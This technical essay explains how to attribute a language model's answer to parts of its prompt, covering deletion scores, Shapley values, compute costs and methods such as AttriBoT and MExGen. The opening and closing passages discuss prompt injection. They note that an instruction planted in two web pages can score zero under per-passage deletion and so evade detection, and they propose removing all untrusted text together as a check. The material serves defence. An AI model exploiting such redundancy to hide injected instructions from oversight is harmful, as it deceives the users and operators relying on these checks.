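| divided credit | MaxShapley, with two key points | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| credit for the fact | group removal | 1 | 1 for the pair | 1 for the pair |

A score of 0 for each copy is useful to someone who wants to cut a single passage from a prompt. The RISE paper adds that repetition should not make a malicious instruction look more important. But scoring copies 0 can also help an attacker who plants the same instruction in two pages. If either page is enough to change the answer, both score 0, and a search for high-scoring passages will miss them.

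Dividing the credit makes more sense when sources compete for a reward or a place in a ranking. Two publishers who independently supply the same date should probably both receive some credit. Dividing it also distinguishes redundant passages from irrelevant ones, although the scores can become very small when there are many copies. Patel and colleagues suggest that a search engine could increase the total credit when independent sources confirm a point, but warn against doing so for copies of the same report.

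Scoring the fact is usually the best choice for an investigator checking what an answer depends on. The date gets a score of 1 whether the prompt states it once or five times, and the investigator can list the passages that state it next to the score. However, the investigator has to find every copy. The group's score also doesn't distinguish five independent reports from one report that four other sites copied, so the investigator has to check the sources to find out.

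## What removals cost while a model is in use

A researcher can leave a computer running overnight to explain one answer, but a search engine or an AI agent that checks its sources while someone waits has only a few seconds. Its operator also pays for every extra run of the model. The methods that handle copies best tend to need the most runs, because they remove many different groups of units.

### Counting the runs

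Suppose a prompt contains 100 passages of 200 tokens each, 20,000 tokens in all, and ignore the much shorter question and answer. With n units, the main rules cost the following:

| Method | Forward passes | With 100 passages | Tokens processed |
|---|---|---|---|
| single-unit deletion | n + 1 | 101 | 2 million |
| deleting every pair as well | n(n − 1)/2 more | 4,950 more | 97 million more |
| Shapley values from m random orders | about m × n | about 5,000 for m = 50 | 50 million |
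| linear surrogate that removes half the units at a time | a fixed number, such as ContextCite's 32 | 32 | 0.3 million |
| exact Shapley values | 2ⁿ | 1.3 × 10³⁰ | 1.3 × 10³⁴ |

The number of tokens processed is a better measure of compute than the number of passes, because a shorter prompt takes less work. Deleting every pair of passages takes about as many passes as sampling 50 random orders, but the sampling processes only half as many tokens, since on average half the passages are missing.

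Liu and colleagues use the common estimate that a model with P parameters performs about 2P arithmetic operations per token. If each unit has T tokens, the deletions therefore take about 2PTn(n − 1) operations, or 2.8 × 10¹⁷ for this prompt and a model with 70 billion parameters. Doubling the number of passages roughly quadruples the number of operations, because the model runs twice as many times on inputs about twice as long.

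No deletion depends on the result of another, so an operator with enough hardware can run all 100 at once. The wait is then about as long as for one deletion, though the bill stays the same. A search that chooses each deletion based on the result of the last one can't save time this way.

### Scoring an old answer or writing a new one

These counts assume that the investigator scores the original answer instead of having the model write a new one. Scoring takes one pass because the model is given the whole answer and can calculate the probabilities of all its tokens in parallel. The model would have to write a new answer one token at a time.

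Liu and colleagues report that generating an answer on HotpotQA, where prompts averaged 1,249 tokens, took 18 GPU-seconds (seconds of work multiplied by the number of GPUs). The average prompt had 41 sentences, so deleting each one in turn and generating a new answer each time would take over 12 minutes of GPU time for a single explanation.

Users have to rely on this more expensive method when a provider hides log-probabilities. Monteiro Paes and colleagues point out that showing the probabilities of only the few likeliest tokens may not be enough, because deleting an important passage can make the original answer very unlikely. Investigators need to be able to get the probability of a text they supply. One of the services that Monteiro Paes and colleagues used, for the model Granite-3.3, offered this.

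Comparing texts also loses information. In tests on two small models, scores from text comparison ranked units somewhat like scores from log-probabilities, with average rank correlations between 0.37 and 0.58. Machine-learning practitioners who compared explanations of a summary still preferred one of the text-based scores, by 64 per cent to 31, but their preference is better evidence of which explanations look convincing than of which are accurate.

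Comparing output text can also miss the small drop in probability from deleting one of two copies, because the model will often write the same answer.

### Why exact Shapley values are out of reach

Guaranteeing exact Shapley values for a black-box model requires all 2ⁿ values of v. Each value has a nonzero coefficient in the formula, so a single unmeasured value could change the scores. Inspecting the model's weights might make some of these measurements unnecessary.

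*On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values* (Marzouk, Bassan and colleagues, 2025) proves that exact interventional SHAP values can be computed in polynomial time for linear regression and decision trees, meaning that the time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. It also proves that the task is NP-hard or similarly intractable for several kinds of neural network, even for the simplest variant, which replaces absent features with fixed reference values.

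*SHAP Meets Tensor Networks* (2025) proves that computing SHAP values is #P-hard even for a network with one hidden layer and only two possible values for each input feature. #P-hard means at least as hard as counting the solutions of a logical formula. The efficiency axiom links the two problems. If absent features take random values, the SHAP values add up to the output for the input being explained minus the average output over all inputs. For a network that outputs 0 or 1, that average shows how many inputs get a 1. A network can encode a logical formula, so a fast way to compute its SHAP values would also be a fast way to count the formula's solutions, which most computer scientists believe is impossible.

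*Verified SHAP* (2026), which concerns provable bounds on the exact values for neural networks, also starts from a #P-hardness result. These hardness results describe the worst case, so they don't rule out approximations or special value functions such as MaxShapley's, whose structure makes the exact calculation easy.

### Making single-unit deletion faster

AttriBoT, a system that Liu and colleagues built, combines several ways to approximate deletion scores with less computation. The simplest is to reuse earlier calculations. For each token, a language model calculates lists of numbers, called keys and values, that it reuses when processing later tokens. In a model that reads from left to right, these numbers depend only on the text up to that token. After deleting passage 80 of 100, the program can therefore keep the keys and values for the first 79 passages and recalculate only those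 for the last 20.

Averaged over all positions, this reuse halves the arithmetic. The measured speed-up was about 1.6 times, and the scores were the same apart from rounding errors. Reuse saves much less for a linear surrogate, because a prompt that lacks a random half of its passages usually differs from the original within the first two or three. Since reuse doesn't change the scores, every redundant copy still scores 0.

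Searching in two stages, from coarse to fine, saves more computation. AttriBoT first deletes whole groups, such as paragraphs, one at a time and keeps only the groups with the highest scores. It joins these into a shorter prompt and deletes their sentences one at a time. Suppose the 100 passages form ten groups of ten and the program keeps two groups. The group deletions process 180,000 tokens and the passage deletions 76,000, which together is about an eighth of the nearly 2 million tokens processed when deleting each passage in turn from the full prompt.

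What happens to copies depends on where they are. Take the three-sentence Harlow Bridge prompt and suppose the program keeps every group with a score above 0:

| Groups | Group scores | Final score of A | Final score of B1 | Final score of B2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A; B1 and B2 | 1; 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| A and B1; B2 | 1; 0 | 1 | 1 | discarded |
| A; B1; B2 | 1; 0; 0 | 0 | discarded | discarded |

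In the first row, the group score shows that the answer depends on the date, but the second stage hides this again by deleting one copy at a time. An operator should therefore keep and report the group scores. In the second row, B1 gets full credit only because the program has removed its substitute. The third row is the worst, because with both dates gone the shortened prompt no longer yields the answer, so even A scores 0. Running the model once on the shortened prompt and comparing the result with v(N) would expose this failure.

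Liu and colleagues found a high correlation between paragraph scores and sums of sentence scores on HotpotQA, which supports the two-stage search only for prompts like the ones they tested. Copies within a paragraph would have made the two scores differ, so they were probably rare, but copies in different paragraphs would not have affected the correlation.

AttriBoT can also have the large model write the answer and a smaller model from the same family calculate how much each deletion changes the answer's probability. For Llama 70B on HotpotQA, the scores from an 8-billion-parameter model had a correlation of 0.94 with the large model's own scores, and those from a 1-billion-parameter model 0.88. In theory, using these smaller models reduces computation by factors of about 9 and 70. Models from a different family were somewhat less accurate.

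Redundancy is a reason for caution here too, because a small model has probably memorized fewer facts and may not detect that a paraphrase gives the same date. It could then assign a high score to a passage that the large model could easily do without. A compromise is to use the small model to pick the most promising sentences and the large model to rescore them. On HotpotQA, the 8-billion-parameter model's ten highest-ranked sentences included 85 per cent of those with unusually high scores on the large model. But this also shortens the prompt, so it can discard copies, as the two-stage search does.

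Combining these techniques made attribution more than 300 times faster than exact deletion and about 30 times faster than generating the answer. Average precision, measured against the sentences that people had marked as important in HotpotQA, fell by only about 10 per cent. The main accuracy test treated exact deletion scores as correct, so it doesn't penalise a method for ignoring copies whose deletion scores are near 0. ContextCite can score lower on this test because it gives such copies part of the credit.

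Liu and colleagues warn users that retrieval may return the same information more than once, and strongly recommend removing duplicates before computing scores. This is easy when pages are identical but much harder when a sentence restates a chart. If the system removes duplicates only after the model has answered, the scores describe a different prompt from the one the model received.

### Splitting only the important sentences

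MExGen, the method of Monteiro Paes and colleagues, needs fewer model runs because it splits only a few of the highest-scoring sentences into phrases or words. In a text of 100 sentences with 20 words each, deleting every word separately takes 2,000 runs. Deleting each sentence takes 100 runs. If the program then splits the top three sentences into words, scoring those 60 words and the 97 whole sentences takes another 157 runs, for a total of 257.

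MExGen leaves the other sentences in the prompt, whereas AttriBoT's two-stage search can discard one copy of a redundant sentence and so make the remaining copy necessary. But with larger models, Monteiro Paes and colleagues chose which sentences to split by deleting one unit at a time. If the prompt contained two copies of the key fact, both would score near 0 at that stage, and the program would probably split other sentences instead.

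Besides deletion, MExGen can use two other rules, C-LIME and L-SHAP. C-LIME fits a linear surrogate, removing at most two or three units at a time and using five or ten runs per unit. If it makes 500 runs on 100 units, and 400 of those runs remove a random pair, the chance that at least one removes a particular pair of copies is about 8 per cent. When it removes at most two units, it can never remove three copies together. L-SHAP estimates a unit's Shapley value by removing only that unit and its close neighbours. With the larger models, it used one neighbour on either side, so it could detect two copies only if they were next to each other.

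To compare methods, the researchers removed the highest-scoring units, up to 20 per cent of the text, and measured the area under the curve of the resulting change in the output. These are the results for Llama-3-8B, where higher is better:

| Dataset | C-LIME | L-SHAP | Single-unit deletion | SHAP's partition explainer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSUM (news summaries) | 22.4 | 22.2 | 22.1 | 20.2 |
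| CNN/Daily Mail (news summaries) | 26.4 | 26.3 | 26.1 | 22.1 |
| SQuAD (questions on a paragraph) | 56.4 | 57.0 | 54.9 | 38.5 |

All three versions of MExGen beat the partition explainer in seven of eight model-dataset pairings, although the partition explainer had at least as many runs. Plain deletion was never more than about 10 per cent below the best version, so the extra runs helped little on these texts. However, the test removes units in order of their scores, and a method gains little on such tests by finding every copy.

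Asking the model which parts of the text mattered most takes even less computation, since it needs only one extra answer, but it doesn't measure what happens when the text is removed. In the same kind of test, Granite-3.3's own ranking for XSUM scored 9.5, compared with 18.9 for deletion with log-probabilities. DeepSeek-V3 came closer on CNN/Daily Mail, with 13.5 against 14.1 for C-LIME. Both models are well behind the state of the art, so newer ones may rank their sources better.

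### Predicting the scores in one pass

The second BERT model that Yang and colleagues trained to predict Shapley values is an *amortised* explainer, meaning that the heavy computation is done in advance. A single added layer converts BERT's numerical representation of each token into a score, so scoring a new text takes one pass and no altered inputs.

Training a model to predict attribution scores requires texts whose scores have already been computed. In the experiments, 5,000 examples were enough for accurate predictions, with reference scores taken from 25 random orders per text. On Yelp reviews this took 184 seconds per text, so 5,000 texts would keep one A100 chip busy for more than ten days. Running Kernel SHAP on 200 masked texts takes about 3.5 seconds per review, so the trained model saves computing time only after roughly 270,000 reviews, though its scores are also more stable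 than Kernel SHAP's. A company that explains millions of decisions by one fixed classifier might find this worthwhile, but it would have to repeat the process after replacing the classifier.

Using training scores that need less computation can make the explainer less expensive to train in computing time. *Selective Explanations* (2024) describes *stochastic amortisation*, in which the explainer learns from noisy estimates based on few samples. If the errors are as often too high as too low, they largely cancel out over many training texts. Errors in the scoring rule itself remain, so an explainer that learns from deletion scores will learn to give copies a score of 0, and one that learns from Shapley values will tend to divide the credit between them.

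To divide it correctly, the explainer must also detect the copies. BERT's representation of a token depends on the surrounding text, so the explainer can in principle learn to do this. But if few training texts contain copies, it may give B1 the score that a unique date would normally get. Because the explainer never removes anything from the new prompt, its output would not reveal the mistake. BERT also accepts only 512 tokens at a time, far fewer than the 20,000 in the prompt with 100 passages.

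### Estimating every deletion at once

The methods so far offer no guarantee of accuracy. In November 2026, Liaw and colleagues published an algorithm that does, under one condition on the model. It makes each unit fade out gradually. A weight wᵢ of 0 leaves unit i in place, a weight of 1 deletes it, and a value between them reduces the attention that the model pays to it. For one unit, the output can then take the form of a power series:

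output = v(N) + c₁w + c₂w² + c₃w³ + …

Setting w to 1 gives the effect of deleting the unit, so the task is to estimate the coefficients for all units without deleting each one.

1. Calculate the gradient at the full prompt. This gives c₁ for every unit at once.
2. Pick a random direction, which changes all the weights together, and calculate how the gradient changes along it. Liaw and colleagues call the result a *sketch*. It contains information about the higher coefficients of every unit, mixed together.
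3. Repeat this with other random directions. Averaging the results, after discarding the most extreme ones, separates the units.
4. Use the same sketches to find the units with the least certain estimates, and delete those for real.

To reach an error proportional to ε with a fixed probability of success, the number of calls to the model grows in proportion to

√log(1/ε) / ε

and never needs to exceed n. Apart from that cap, the number of units doesn't matter. A direct adaptation of an earlier method would need a number proportional to log(n)/ε², up to smaller factors.

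Liaw and colleagues also proved that any algorithm that gets the same kind of information from the model needs at least this many calls, up to a constant factor. In their proof, the model's output depends on pairs of weights through a random table of numbers, and the deletion effects are the table's diagonal entries. Each call reveals only mixtures of entries, so after too few calls some of the diagonal remains unpredictable.

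The formula omits large constants. With the settings in the proof, an ε of 0.01 and a 99 per cent chance of success, the algorithm makes about 114,000 calls. It would save calls only on a prompt with more units than that, such as a very long text split into single tokens. Settings in a proof are usually far more cautious than practice requires, but each call computes gradients and higher derivatives, which takes more work than an ordinary forward pass and requires access to the model's weights.

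The condition on the model is *stability*. Let Tᵣ be the table of all coefficients of degree r, including those that multiply the weights of different units. Its overall size, the square root of the sum of its squared entries, must satisfy

size of Tᵣ ≤ α(B) / Bʳ

for every positive B, where α(B) should not grow with the length of the prompt. In other words, complicated joint effects must shrink quickly as their degree rises. The guaranteed error is ε × α(4), so a model with larger joint effects gets a weaker guarantee.

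The Harlow Bridge prompt shows what this means for copies. If its formula also holds for partly faded sentences, with weights w_A, w₁ and w₂, the output is

1 − w_A − w₁w₂ + w_A·w₁·w₂

The term −w₁w₂ is the joint effect of the two dates. It is zero when only one date is deleted, so even a perfectly accurate algorithm returns a score of 0 for B1. The copy also loosens the guarantee by raising the smallest possible α(4) from about 11 to about 26.

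An earlier sketching method, which Gunn developed for training data, might do better. It estimates the effects of deleting arbitrary groups, and the resources it needs grow only with the logarithm of the number of groups. In principle, it could estimate the effect of removing each of the 4,950 possible pairs among 100 passages in a prompt. Liaw and colleagues studied only one unit at a time.

They describe their experiment as a minimal proof of concept. They asked Llama-3.2-1B what colour a heated coating turns, using a prompt of 12 chunks, only one of which contained the answer. They measured that chunk's effect exactly by deleting it, because it had the largest gradient, and estimated the effects of the other 11 from eight sketches at a time. Over the four degrees they measured, the coefficients shrank as stability requires, and the estimates varied less than those of the earlier method.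 With only 12 chunks, as they acknowledge, deleting each one in turn may be faster. A second copy of the answer would have made the test harder, because both copies could then have gradients close to zero, and neither would be selected for exact deletion.

### Checking sources and actions as they happen

The acceptable delay depends on what the scores are for. A system that credits its sources can show the answer first and add the scores a moment later, or calculate them only when a reader asks. Cutting unimportant passages from a prompt saves money only if the operator will use the shortened prompt again, because calculating the scores already requires running the model on the full prompt at least once. When an agent is about to send a message or make a payment, a check is useful only if it finishes before the agent acts.

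The two speed-ups Liu and colleagues report imply that exact deletion takes about ten times as long as writing the answer. For an average HotpotQA answer, exact deletion takes around 180 GPU-seconds, writing the answer takes 18, and the fastest version of AttriBoT takes 0.6. If the large model occupies all four chips of one of their servers, a user would wait about 45 seconds for exact scores, or well under a second for scores from a stand-in model on a single chip. These estimates come from experiments with short prompts on A100 chips. In a working product, queues and longer prompts would add to the delays.

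The main worry with an agent is usually that its action results from an instruction hidden in a web page or an email rather than from the user's request. Scoring each passage separately can miss an instruction planted in two pages, so the operator can first remove all the untrusted text together and measure how probable the proposed action remains. This takes one extra pass regardless of the number of pages, and the effect can't be masked by copies within the untrusted text because they are all removed at once.

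A large drop shows that the action depends on outside text. This does not prove an attack, because someone who asks an agent to pay an invoice wants the amount to come from the invoice. The system can then ask the user to confirm, or use more runs to find the passage responsible. A small drop is reassuring only if the agent has not already copied the instruction into its own notes or reasoning, so the check has to remove those too.
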